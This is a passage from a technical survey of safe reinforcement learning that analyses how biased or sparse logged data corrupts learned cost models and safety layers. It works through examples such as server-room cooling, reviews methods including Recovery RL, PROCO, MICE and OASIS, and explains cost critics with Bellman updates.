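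These models steered towards targets instead of correcting another policy's actions, but a safety layer depends on the same sensitivities. The experiment also shows that an operator can sometimes allow random actions on a live plant if the actions stay within a narrow range and change slowly.

### How careful operation biases the sensitivity

A short calculation gives the size of the error that a missing drift term causes. Consider one setting in one state, where the signal truly changes by $d+ga$ and the model predicts $\hat g a$. Least squares chooses $\hat g$ to minimise

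$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d+ga-\hat g a)^2\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[a(d+ga-\hat g a)]=0$, and therefore

$$\hat g=g+d\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}.$$

This follows from the loss that Dalal and colleagues use, though they don't report it. The second term is zero for their random actions because those actions have zero mean.

Suppose instead that the signal rises by 0.03 per step on its own, the true sensitivity is 0.2, and an operator brakes near the limit with a mean action of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $\mathbb{E}[a^2]=0.25+0.01=0.26$, and the estimate is

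$$\hat g=0.2-\frac{0.03\times0.5}{0.26}\approx0.142.$$

Now a new policy proposes an action of 0.5 when the signal is 0.08 below the limit. The model predicts a rise of 0.071, so the layer lets the action through. The signal actually rises by 0.13 and ends up 0.05 over the limit.

Validation on more data from the same operator would not expose this. Ignoring sensor noise, the typical (root-mean-square) error on the operator's actions is about 0.006, a tenth of the error on the new policy's action. If the logged actions had been random with zero mean, the estimated sensitivity would have been correct but the typical error would have been 0.03, because the model can't account for the drift. So the log that gives the lower error also gives the worse sensitivity, as in Dalal and colleagues' comparison. (Even with the correct sensitivity, the model would predict a rise of 0.10 instead of 0.13,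 and the slack would have to cover the difference.)

A more skilful operator can make the estimate worse. In this example, an operator who always chose an action of −0.15 would cancel the drift and hold the signal steady, so the fitted sensitivity would be zero. The layer would then have no direction in which to correct an action. Lazic and colleagues mention a similar risk, that a model trained on steady records may simply learn to predict no change.

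The same formula offers a possible explanation for the poor results with held actions. Those actions average zero over the whole log, but not necessarily in each state. A spaceship that starts from rest and holds one thrust will be moving towards a wall only if it has been thrusting towards that wall. The made-up ship from earlier coasts 0.04 units per step, and full thrust changes that distance by 0.005. If the logged thrust in states where the ship is moving towards a wall has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate is $0.005+0.04\times0.7/0.5=0.061$, about twelve times the true value, because the regression attributes the ship's coasting to its thrust. A layer using this estimate would greatly overestimate the effect of reverse thrust and apply too little of it.

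The Ball tasks have almost no drift, so the explanation there must be different. In these tasks, the action sets the ball's velocity, which is also part of the state. After the first step of a held-action episode, the velocity nearly determines the action, so the log contains about one action per state. In three dimensions, one action per state is not enough to determine the sensitivities. No experiment has tested this explanation.

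Adding a drift term removes the bias, but the logged actions must then vary enough to separate drift from sensitivity. The variance of the estimated sensitivity is roughly $\sigma^2/(n\operatorname{Var}(a))$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $n$ the number of samples. Actions drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 have a variance of 0.33, compared with 0.01 for the braking operator's actions. The operator's log would therefore need about 33 times as many samples for the same precision.

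Physical knowledge can make up for some of the missing variation. Di Natale and colleagues built a model with a separate linear part for heating and cooling power, so that more heating always raises the predicted temperature. The model still has to learn the size of this effect from the data. It was about as accurate as the LSTM on validation data.

### Logs without violations

Dalal and colleagues describe their logged data as always within operating limits, because their logging episodes stopped at the boundary. Their model doesn't need examples of violations because it predicts a continuous reading. A log in which the room never exceeded 24°C can still show how fan speed affects temperature, and the model can extend that relationship to 25°C if the relationship doesn't change near the limit.

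The logged data should include the final transition of each episode, the one that crosses the boundary. In a noisy system, the same action will sometimes push the signal across the boundary and sometimes leave it just short. Deleting the crossings leaves only the cases where the signal moved less, so a model fitted to them will underestimate how far the action moves the signal.

Violations matter much more if the log records only whether a limit was broken. A cost critic for such a log might estimate the discounted probability $Q$ of a future violation from the relation

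$$Q(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the action taken in the next state. If $c$ is always 0 in the log, then $Q=0$ everywhere satisfies this exactly. The critic would fit the data perfectly and rate every action as safe.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) therefore ask for recorded violations in *Recovery RL*. They train a critic of this kind and a recovery policy, which takes over when the critic predicts too high a risk. The data must show different ways of breaking the constraints, but needn't show how to do the task. For the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For two tasks in which a gripper must lift a block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the gripper towards the block and added noise to its movements once it was close.

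Violations were a small part of most of these datasets. One navigation task had 455 in 8,000 transitions, and the simpler block task had 363 in 20,000. A task in which a physical surgical robot had to avoid printed obstacles had 649 in 6,000.

Pretraining on these data was critical in the simpler block task. Removing it reduced performance much more than removing the method's later updates during learning. A dataset of 1,000 transitions still worked well, but smaller ones did not. If the share of violations stayed the same, those 1,000 transitions included only about 18 violations. This suggests that a few well-chosen failures can be enough, at least for one simulated task. Results on the physical robot were less encouraging. Its violations happened while the recovery policy was inactive, so the critic had not detected the danger in time.

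Many methods that learn safe policies from logs assume that the logs contain unsafe examples, though few operators would overheat a server room to collect them. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), for instance, starts from a dataset with both safe and unsafe trajectories.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) generates the missing examples instead. It addresses states that are within the limits but from which a violation is unavoidable. A robot log can contain many such states if staff stop the robot just before each collision. A learning algorithm would treat these states as safe because the data contains no violations.

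The PROCO method first asks a large language model to write a cost function from a description of the sensor readings and the constraint. The prompt asks for a cautious function that also marks near-violations as unsafe. The researchers then check that the function flags all of 100 real unsafe samples and between 10 and 30 per cent of the samples in the safe log. If it doesn't, the language model gets the figures and tries again, up to ten times. In one task, the constraint was to stay at least 0.3 metres from a hazard. The first function used that distance and flagged 2 per cent of the safe samples, the second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40 per cent, and the third and final one used 0.45 metres.

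PROCO also trains several dynamics models on the log. Starting from logged states, it simulates the new policy's actions with some added noise and keeps the trajectories that contain a violation according to the cost function. It then trains a critic on the logged and simulated data to identify states from which a violation is unavoidable.

Xue and colleagues tested this on 17 simulated tasks after removing all unsafe data from the training logs. The safety threshold was a normalised cost of 1, so a policy that met it could still cause some violations. FISOR, an existing algorithm for learning safe policies from logs, averaged 10.70 on its own and met the threshold in none of the tasks. With PROCO, its average fell to 0.60 and it met the threshold in 15. Two other algorithms also improved with PROCO, from 2 safe tasks to 8 and from 1 to 12.

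However, FISOR's average normalised reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, well below the 0.36 that simple imitation of the log achieved. The method also works less well with no violations at all. The 100 unsafe samples served only to check the cost function, but without any rounds of checking and feedback, the average cost was 1.45 instead of 0.60.

The dynamics models must also predict transitions into regions that the log never covers. PROCO limits this extrapolation by simulating only one step at a time and treating the unsafe region as closer than it really is. In the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn, longer simulations made the policies less safe.

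An operator with a numerical temperature limit could skip the language model, since "above 24.5°C" already defines the cost function. The simulated violations would still help train a critic that looks several steps ahead.

### Logs without cost labels

Sometimes a log doesn't contain the safety signal. It may record only that a supervisor or an automatic monitor stopped an episode, not which earlier actions were to blame. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) aim to recover a cost for every step from these stop labels.

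They train an LSTM to predict from the first part of an episode whether it will end in a violation. The cost of a step is the amount by which that prediction rises:

$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1},$$

where $\hat C_t$ is the prediction after step $t$ and the prediction before the first step counts as zero. The last step also receives whatever is needed to make the costs add up to the true label. Suppose the predictions in an episode that ends in a violation are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The four costs are then 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 1. The third step gets the most blame because that is where the violation became likely.

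Gelo and colleagues prove that, because the inferred costs always add up to the label, the same policies meet a limit on expected total cost before and after the change, however inaccurate the LSTM is. The proof uses undiscounted totals. With a discount factor below 1, moving a cost to an earlier step makes it count for more. The result also covers only limits on the total, so it doesn't justify applying a per-step limit to the inferred costs.

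They tested the method in simulation on highway driving and on a robot arm that had to avoid a spherical hazard, with 5,000 logged episodes for each. Violation rates fell roughly fivefold, without a statistically significant loss of reward. On the highway, the method was also more robust than the alternatives when they shifted the stop labels by up to 15 steps or flipped 20 per cent of them.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers trained policies with several cost budgets for each method and evaluated the one with the fewest violations. That may not be possible when all testing has to happen on a real machine. The researchers also acknowledge that the log still needs good coverage, that the method handles only one yes-or-no constraint, and that the inferred costs reflect statistical association rather than cause.

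The last limit is especially serious for a safety layer. If a car usually brakes just before a collision, a step with braking may receive a high cost because braking is a sign of danger. A layer that treated the high cost as an effect of braking could correct the action in the wrong direction.

Other methods need even less labelling. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) starts with a few trajectories known to be undesirable and a large unlabelled collection of mixed quality. It trains a cost model to give the undesirable trajectories a higher total cost than the others. In one navigation task, results worsened steadily as the number of undesirable examples fell from 50 to 5, because the examples covered fewer kinds of bad behaviour. *SafeMIL* (2025) uses similar data and treats each trajectory as a group of steps that share one label. Such models estimate how undesirable a step looks,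 which helps train a policy, but they don't predict a reading that a safety layer can compare with a limit.

### Checking a log before training

An engineer can find many of these problems before fitting a cost model. To check how much the actions vary, the engineer can train a separate model to predict each logged action from the state. Where its predictions are almost perfect, the log has about one action per state. Its errors for different settings should vary independently, because the log can't separate the effects of two settings that always move together. If the cost model has no drift term, the average action in each group of similar states also matters.

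Once the model is fitted, it's worth raising each setting in it to see how the prediction changes. More cooling, for example, should lower the predicted air temperature. *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control* (2024) recommends testing these responses as well as accuracy.

The number of samples near the limit matters more than the total. For a layer that enforces 24.5°C, the engineer might count the transitions that start between 24 and 25°C, with separate counts for increases and decreases in cooling. If nearly all of them are increases, the log contains little data on decreases, which are the actions the layer most needs to stop. Samples from steady operation can also far outnumber the informative ones. After their exploration phase, Lazic and colleagues added a new sample to the training data only if the model's error on it was more than twice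 the typical error. The same rule could shorten a long log, although it would also favour samples from faulty sensors.

The labels depend mainly on whether the log contains the safety signal at every step or only an alarm. Each reading should also be matched in time with the action that the equipment executed. A delay of one five-minute step would pair each reading with the wrong action.

The log should record why each episode ended. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a format that separates true endings from episodes cut off by a time limit. A cost critic needs to treat the two differently because a cut-off episode could still have led to a violation later. Takeovers by an operator or a backup controller need their own label. If the log marks them as ordinary safe endings, the critic will learn that the states just before an emergency takeover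 carry no future cost.

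## How a mismatch between data and policy leads to unsafe actions

A cost model fitted to sparse logged data will make many errors, but most of them never cause a violation. An error can cause one only if it makes an action look safer than it is and the safety layer lets that action through.

### From a wrong sensitivity to a violation

When the linear layer corrects an action, it picks one whose predicted reading is exactly at the limit. Write $\hat g$ for the learned sensitivities and $g$ for the true ones. The prediction is then $\bar c+\hat g^\top a_{\text{exec}}=C$, while the actual reading is $\bar c+g^\top a_{\text{exec}}$ if the true response is also linear and has no drift. Subtracting one from the other gives

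$$\text{excess over the limit}=(g-\hat g)^\top a_{\text{exec}}.$$

In the earlier worked example, the signal was 0.85, the limit was 0.90, and the layer corrected the action from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.1) using learned sensitivities of (0.2, 0.1). If the true sensitivities are (0.3, 0.1), the corrected action takes the signal to $0.85+0.06+0.01=0.92$, which is over the limit. The correction still makes the violation much smaller, since the original action would have taken the signal to 1.13.

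A corrected action has no spare margin below the enforced limit, so if the model's predictions are too low as often as they are too high, about half of all corrected actions will break that limit. An action that passes unchanged is usually far enough below the limit to stay there despite a small error. For a corrected action, the only protection is the slack between the enforced limit and the real one. If the real limit were 0.95, for example, the reading of 0.92 would do no harm.

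Scaling up all the learned sensitivities makes the layer safe only while the corrected action still raises the signal. Underestimating the sensitivities is the danger when the signal is rising towards the limit. When the layer has to bring the signal back down, overestimating them is dangerous because its correction is then too small. Suppose the signal is already at 0.93 and the policy proposes (0, 0). The layer executes (−0.12, −0.06), which should bring the reading back to 0.90. If the true sensitivities are only half the learned ones, the reading falls only to 0.915.

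### A low average error

Engineers usually judge a model by its average error on held-out data from the log. Suppose that 1 per cent of the logged states lie near the limit, where the typical error is 0.2, and that the error everywhere else is 0.002. The average over the log is

$$0.01\times0.2+0.99\times0.002\approx0.004.$$

Now a new policy spends 30 per cent of its time near the limit, perhaps because running warmer saves energy. The same model's average error is then $0.3\times0.2+0.7\times0.002\approx0.061$, about 15 times as high as before. If the limit applies at every step, even 0.061 understates the relevant error, which is the 0.2 near the limit.

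The root-mean-square error on this log is about 0.020, five times the average error. For normally distributed errors, it would be only about a quarter larger than the average. A large gap means that a few samples have very large errors, and an engineer can then check whether those samples lie near the limit.

A standard bound relates the two averages. Let $e(s,a)$ be the size of the model's error, $d_D(s,a)$ how often the pair occurs in the log, and $d_\pi(s,a)$ how often it occurs when the new policy and its layer run the plant. Then

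$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]=\sum_{s,a} d_D(s,a)\,\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}\,e(s,a)\;\le\;\max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_D[e].$$

The fraction is called the density ratio. In the example, it is $0.30/0.01=30$ near the limit, assuming the policy visits the states there in the same proportions as they appear in the log. The bound is then about 0.12, which is twice the actual figure but quite tight for a bound of this kind.

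The bound guarantees nothing if the new policy ever reaches a state and action that the log doesn't contain, because the ratio is then infinite. This usually happens when the log comes from a deterministic controller, which takes only one action in each state. The model may still predict well outside the log if the plant behaves smoothly, but the bound can't show that.

A finite bound can also be useless. Suppose the slack is 0.1 and an engineer wants to know how often the error exceeds it. By Markov's inequality, this happens in at most a fraction $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]/0.1$ of steps. The bound of 0.12 on the average error only limits this fraction to 1.2, which rules out nothing because a fraction of steps can't exceed 1. The true fraction in the example is 30 per cent.

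### Logs that are too bold or too careful

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, used a measure of mismatch that is always finite. The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the cost limit, and let $\pi$ be a policy learned from the log. The difference between their expected total costs satisfies

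$$|V_c^{\pi}-V_c^{\pi^*}|\le\frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(D_{\text{TV}}(d_D,d^*)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi^*(\cdot\mid s))\big]\Big),$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step, and $d_D$ and $d^*$ are the distributions of states in the log and under $\pi^*$. The first distance measures how far the log is from the states the best policy would visit, and the second how far the learned policy's choices are from the best policy's.

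This bound also becomes uninformative quickly. Total discounted cost cannot exceed $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound rules nothing out once the two distances add up to a half. If the best policy spends 30 per cent of its time near the limit but only 1 per cent of the logged data comes from there, the first distance alone is at least 0.29, which already allows a gap of 58 per cent of that maximum.

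Many algorithms that learn from logs keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, so that it avoids actions the log doesn't cover. Yao and colleagues trace the mismatch to differences between that behaviour policy and $\pi^*$, the highest-reward policy that meets the cost limit. They call a dataset *tempting* if its behaviour policy earned more reward than $\pi^*$, which means it must have broken the limit. They call a dataset *conservative* if its behaviour policy had both lower reward and lower cost than $\pi^*$. A new policy that stays close to a tempting dataset also breaks the limit, even without any error in a cost model, and one that stays close to a conservative dataset gives up reward.

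A safety layer usually benefits more from a tempting log, which contains many transitions near and beyond the limit, where the cost model needs data. A conservative log is safe to imitate, but it contains few of these transitions, so the cost model's predictions are unreliable in the region where the layer has to act. Most industrial logs are conservative.

One way to reduce the mismatch is to give more weight to the good parts of the log. Yao and colleagues found that this worked when the dataset covered the full range of behaviour, but didn't work well on a "tempting" dataset, which lacked the necessary safe and rewarding data. They therefore trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate short sequences of states with a chosen total cost and reward. Separate models fitted to the same log filled in the actions, rewards and costs, and they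 ran an existing learning algorithm on the result. They report better safety and reward than earlier methods.

But the generated costs are themselves predictions. If the cost model assigns a low cost to some risky behaviour, the new dataset will present that behaviour as safe. Asking for sequences with high reward and low cost may make this more likely, and every learned safety check has a similar problem.

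### Errors that selection makes worse

Suppose a hundred possible actions would each take the signal to 0.95, above the limit of 0.90, and the model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The model will then predict a signal below 0.90 for about 16 of the actions, and the check will pass them. The average error for those 16 is about −0.076, although it is zero for the whole group, because the check passes only actions whose signal the model underestimates by more than 0.05.

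A policy trained for reward adds to this. If actions closer to the limit earn more, the policy will try many of them, and it gets the full benefit of those the layer leaves alone. Over many updates it drifts towards the places where the model underestimates the cost. A fixed model never improves there, so the policy can go on exploiting the same error for the rest of training. The effect might also be strong in a system like that of Luo and colleagues, which chose among up to 100,000 candidate settings. (Neighbouring candidates share most of their error, so this is far fewer than 100,000 independent chances to be wrong.)

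The projection also introduces a selection effect, even for a single proposal. It changes each setting in proportion to its learned sensitivity, so it relies most on the settings that appear to have the most influence. Suppose a plant has 12 settings and only the first affects the signal, with a sensitivity of 0.2. The model estimates that sensitivity correctly but gives each of the other 11 settings a spurious sensitivity of 0.05 or −0.05. The policy proposes changing only the first setting, and the model correctly predicts a reading 0.10 over the limit.

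Here $\hat g^\top\hat g=0.04+11\times0.0025=0.0675$, so the multiplier is $0.10/0.0675\approx1.48$. The layer lowers the first setting by $1.48\times0.2\approx0.30$, which reduces the signal by 0.059. The rest of the predicted reduction comes from the 11 settings that have no effect, so the reading ends up 0.041 over the limit. The signs of the spurious sensitivities don't matter, because the layer moves each of those settings in the direction predicted to lower the signal, so even errors that roughly average out across settings always produce a shortfall.

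Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, looked for a selection effect in cost critics, which estimate total future cost. In the simplest case, an algorithm updates its estimate for one step using the lowest estimate among the next actions. If each estimate contains zero-mean noise $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a'}\big(Q_C(s',a')+\epsilon_{a'}\big)\Big]\le\min_{a'}Q_C(s',a').$$

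For instance, if ten actions each have a true cost of 1 and the estimates have normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate averages about 0.85. That low value then becomes the target for the previous step, so the bias spreads to earlier steps. A one-step cost model doesn't compound the bias this way because its targets are measured readings.

In tests of two standard algorithms for learning under a limit on total cost, CPO and PID Lagrangian, the critics consistently and significantly underestimated the cost across the environments, throughout training. The tests compared each critic's estimate for various states with the actual discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes under the current policy.

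Their remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of recent states in which the policy incurred a cost, and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It finds the 10 stored states nearest to the current one, in a compressed representation, and computes

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i}\frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001,$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to stored state $i$. An identical state contributes 1 to the sum, and one at a squared distance of 0.001 contributes a half. A weight on the extra cost shrinks if the critic starts to overestimate.

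Gao and colleagues tested this on four simulated navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. They ran each method with six random seeds, for ten million steps per run, with a limit of 25 on total cost. MICE substantially reduced violations while achieving similar or better reward, and in the running tasks the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. The gap between estimated and true cost also shrank towards zero.

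To test whether the extra cost simply made the policy more cautious, an experiment replaced it with a fixed constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so adding cost everywhere is a poor substitute for adding it near known danger. Taking the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it.

This is good evidence that cost critics tend to underestimate cost and that correcting the error helps, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The two algorithms' critics evaluate the current policy and don't take a minimum over actions, so the inequality above applies only indirectly, through policy updates that push the estimated cost down. A critic that lags behind a changing policy might also contribute to the underestimate. The critics learned from fresh experience, so the bias didn't come from gaps in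 a log. It would probably be worse with a fixed log, because no new data arrives to correct a low estimate. MICE also uses fresh trajectories to set the weight on its extra cost, and a log cannot supply them.

### Shift caused by the layer

A plant usually reaches unfamiliar states because of a new policy, but the safety layer can also drive it into them. In the earlier server room example, the room warms by 0.3°C per step with the fans off, and each percentage point of fan speed cools it by 0.01°C. The logged speeds were all near 40 per cent, and a model without a drift term estimated that each point cools the room by only 0.0025°C. Suppose the layer enforces an upper limit of 24.5°C and the policy, trained to save energy, always proposes switching the fans off.

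At 24.4°C the model predicts no change with the fans off, so the layer accepts the proposal and the room warms to 24.7°C. The layer now has to cool the room by 0.2°C. According to its model, that takes a fan speed of 80 per cent, but the room cools by 0.5°C, to 24.2°C. The layer accepts the next two proposals, and the room warms to 24.8°C. The layer then runs the fans at full speed, and the temperature drops to 24.1°C.

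| Step | Temperature before | Fan speed executed | Temperature after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4°C | 0% | 24.7°C |
| 2 | 24.7°C | 80% | 24.2°C |
| 3 | 24.2°C | 0% | 24.5°C |
| 4 | 24.5°C | 0% | 24.8°C |
| 5 | 24.8°C | 100% | 24.1°C |

The log contains nothing like this sequence. Every fan speed in the sequence is far from 40 per cent, and the corrections are as unlike the logged data as the proposals. In a real room, switching between off and full speed could also disturb things that the model leaves out, such as air pressure, which would change how the temperature responds. The slack of 0.5°C is enough here to keep the temperature from passing 25°C, but a slack of 0.2°C would not be.

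A more accurate layer also changes which states are common. If the policy keeps proposing too little cooling and the layer keeps correcting it, the room settles at the enforced temperature limit and stays there for hours. The old controller may have passed through that temperature only briefly, while speeding up the fans. If so, the layer makes most of its decisions near a temperature for which the log has few samples, nearly all with the fans speeding up.

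The policy may also be operating outside its training distribution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* points out that executing actions other than the policy's own causes a distribution shift that policy training doesn't always account for. If engineers add the layer only at deployment, each correction can put the policy in a state it never met in training. The action it proposes there may be poor and need another correction, which takes it further from the states it was trained on.

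Dalal and colleagues' experiments largely avoided this mismatch because their log came from random actions taken from random starting positions, so it included thrust in every direction near the walls. Industrial logs usually lack such broad coverage.

### Critics with and without the action as input

The same paper tests how a critic's design affects its errors in unfamiliar conditions, using a walking task with a simulated four-legged robot. The critic predicts whether the robot will avoid a fall or other failure that ends the episode over the next several steps. If a proposed action lowers that prediction too much, the safety layer changes the motor commands.

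One version of the critic takes only the state as input. To evaluate an action, the layer predicts the next state with the simulator's standard physics model, and the critic then scores that state. The other version takes the state and the action together and learns directly from what happened after each action. Both lead to the same kind of linear constraint and closed-form correction. The policies were trained on flat ground with randomly varied physics, using five seeds for each version. They were then tested with stronger pushes, on uneven ground and with random noise in the actions.

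When the robot was pushed or on uneven ground, the state-action version had a clearly higher success rate and reward than the state-only version. The standard physics model no longer matched the robot's conditions, so the state-only version evaluated next states that didn't occur. In one recorded episode, its safety estimate for the predicted state dropped to about 0.5, while the estimate for the state the robot actually reached stayed close to 1, so the layer made large corrections that the robot didn't need. With an error in the other direction, the layer would have missed a real fall.

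With action noise, the state-action version was slightly better when the noise was rare, but the state-only version was better when it was frequent. The researchers attribute this to noise entering the state-action critic directly as an input. This fits the wider pattern, because a critic that learns the effects of actions from data needs data on those actions, and frequent random noise produces many actions that are rare in training. A physics model can handle an unusual action as long as its physics is right.

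The comparison changes both the critic's inputs and the reliance on a physics model, so it doesn't show which matters more. Both critics also kept learning while the policy trained, and neither came from a fixed log. If the actions in a log hardly vary, the state-action design might lose much of its advantage. An operator with a decent physical model of the plant would then have a reason to prefer the state-only design, provided the plant still matches the model.

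The better version also performed worse under the shift. With pushes on flat ground, it classed 8.0 per cent of unsafe episodes as safe. On uneven ground, which was not in its training data, this rose to 17.6 per cent, and the average warning before a failure fell from 30 steps to 25, or from about 0.6 to 0.5 seconds. These figures are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size, because the paper also reports accuracies of 62 and 58 per cent, which are hard to reconcile with such low error rates.

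### When model error matters little

Some errors in the learned sensitivities cancel out. If the true sensitivities in the first example were (0.1, 0.3) instead of (0.2, 0.1), both learned values would be badly wrong, but the corrected action (0.2, 0.1) would still bring the signal to exactly 0.90. Errors are also mostly harmless when the signal is far from the limit, because the layer would let the action through either way.

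Fresh measurements help more reliably. The linear layer starts each prediction from the current reading, so it doesn't carry its last error forward. Suppose there is one setting and no drift, and the policy always proposes more than the layer allows. The layer then executes $a=(C-c_t)/\hat g$, where $c_t$ is the current reading, and the next reading satisfies

$$c_{t+1}-C=\Big(1-\frac{g}{\hat g}\Big)(c_t-C).$$

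With a true sensitivity of 0.3 and a learned one of 0.2, the factor is −0.5. A reading 0.05 below the limit is followed by one 0.025 above it, then one 0.0125 below, and the swings die out. An error of a third in the sensitivity causes one small overshoot, which a modest slack can cover. If the true sensitivity is more than twice the learned one (in the server room it was four times), the factor is below −1 and the swings grow until the actuators reach their bounds or the policy's proposals change.

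No such help is available for a cost critic, because no sensor measures total future cost. Even so, a test in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) seems to suggest that a poor critic is not especially dangerous. The method trains a critic on logged data to estimate the lowest total cost that can follow each action, ignoring reward. It then trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping to actions whose estimated cost fits the remaining budget. To test the effect of critic quality, Brahmanage and Kumar stopped the critic's training after 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the usual steps. *Beyond Hard Constraints* describes the result as slightly more violations and calls the effect minor.

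Their figures are less reassuring. The table gives cost relative to the budget, so a value above 1 means the policy was unsafe.

| Task | 20% of critic training | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 2.79 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 0.50 |
| CarCircle2 | 2.49 | 3.36 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
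| HopperVelocity | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The effect of training the critic less is fairly described as "minor" in the two Goal tasks, where a car drives to a target past hazards, and in HalfCheetahVelocity, a running task with a speed limit. HopperVelocity goes just over the cost budget with 20 per cent of the training. In the two Circle tasks, where a car earns reward for circling quickly without crossing a boundary, the least-trained critic led to about five times the cost of the fully trained one, and both tasks still exceeded the budget with 80 per cent of the training. Reward in CarCircle1 was also higher with the least-trained critic (0.68 compared with 0.50), as one would expect if the critic was letting risky actions through because it underestimated their cost.

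In another test, the effect depended heavily on the task. One training parameter sets how strongly the critic's estimates lean towards the lowest-cost outcomes in the log. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the cost from 0.07 to 3.09 in the BallRun task but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.11 in DroneRun.

The early-stopping test also doesn't measure the effect of a mismatch between data and policy. It varies only how long the critic trains. The log and the method stay the same, and the method keeps the policy close to logged actions. A half-trained critic is wrong about those actions too, but the policy rarely tries actions outside the log, where the errors may be much larger. The three stable tasks suggest that a mediocre critic can be good enough for a policy that stays near its log, but a policy that keeps learning from its own experience can move away from the log.

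## Training the cost model together with the policy

Joint training lets the cost model keep learning as the policy moves away from the logged data. How much this can help depends on the kind of cost the model predicts.

### Immediate cost and future cost

The environment determines the immediate cost of an action. If running the fans at 40 per cent cools a server room from 24.4°C to 24.3°C, it does so under any policy. A new policy visits other states and tries other actions, so a one-step cost model has to be accurate for those too, but the correct prediction for each state and action stays the same.

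Total future cost also depends on what the policy does next. A cost critic estimates

$$Q_C^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k c_{t+k}\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big],$$

and the correct value changes whenever the policy $\pi$ does, even for a state and action that are already in the data.

The algorithm doesn't have to wait for an episode to end before it can learn this sum. Total cost is the immediate cost plus the discounted total cost from the next state. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm therefore moves $Q_C(s,a)$ towards the target

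$$c+\gamma\,Q_C\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

This is the *Bellman update*. Its second term is the critic's current estimate for the action the policy would now choose in $s'$.

Suppose a robot stands two steps from a ledge, its policy always moves forward, and $\gamma=0.9$. The first step has a cost of 0. The second takes the robot over the ledge, which has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. The critic's estimates start at zero. The first round of updates raises the estimate for the second step to 1 but leaves the estimate for the first at $0+0.9\times0=0$, because its target uses the old estimate for the second step. The next round raises the estimate for the first step to 0.9.

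Now the policy learns to stop before the ledge. The correct value for the first step drops from 0.9 to 0, although the transition and its immediate cost have not changed. A one-step model would have output the correct values both before and after the policy changed, 0 for the first step and 1 for the second.

The critic has an advantage if the robot needs two steps to stop. A layer with a one-step model would intervene only at the ledge, when it is too late, while a layer with the critic would intervene one step earlier, based on the estimate of 0.9.

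Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, require $Q_C\le\delta$ in every state and relate $\delta$ to the constraint's lookahead. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation that is certain to happen $k$ steps from now adds $0.99^k$ to $Q_C$. Their choice of $\delta=0.1$ therefore rules out any certain violation within about 229 steps, provided the critic is accurate, but it would allow a 10 per cent chance of an immediate violation. Raising $\delta$ to 1 removes the lookahead, and when they did this in a cart-pole balancing task, the policy no longer reached zero cost.

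### One pass through the loop

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues is a typical example of joint training. At each step:

1. The policy proposes an action, and the algorithm adds random noise to it for exploration.
2. The layer corrects the action if the critic predicts too much future cost.
3. The system executes the corrected action and returns the next state, a reward and a cost.
4. The algorithm stores the transition in a *replay buffer*, a large memory of past experience.
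5. It draws a random batch from the buffer and applies the Bellman update to the cost critic and to a similar critic for reward.
6. It adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimated reward and acceptable estimated cost.

The noise comes before the correction here, so the layer checks it too, unlike in the algorithm of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues.

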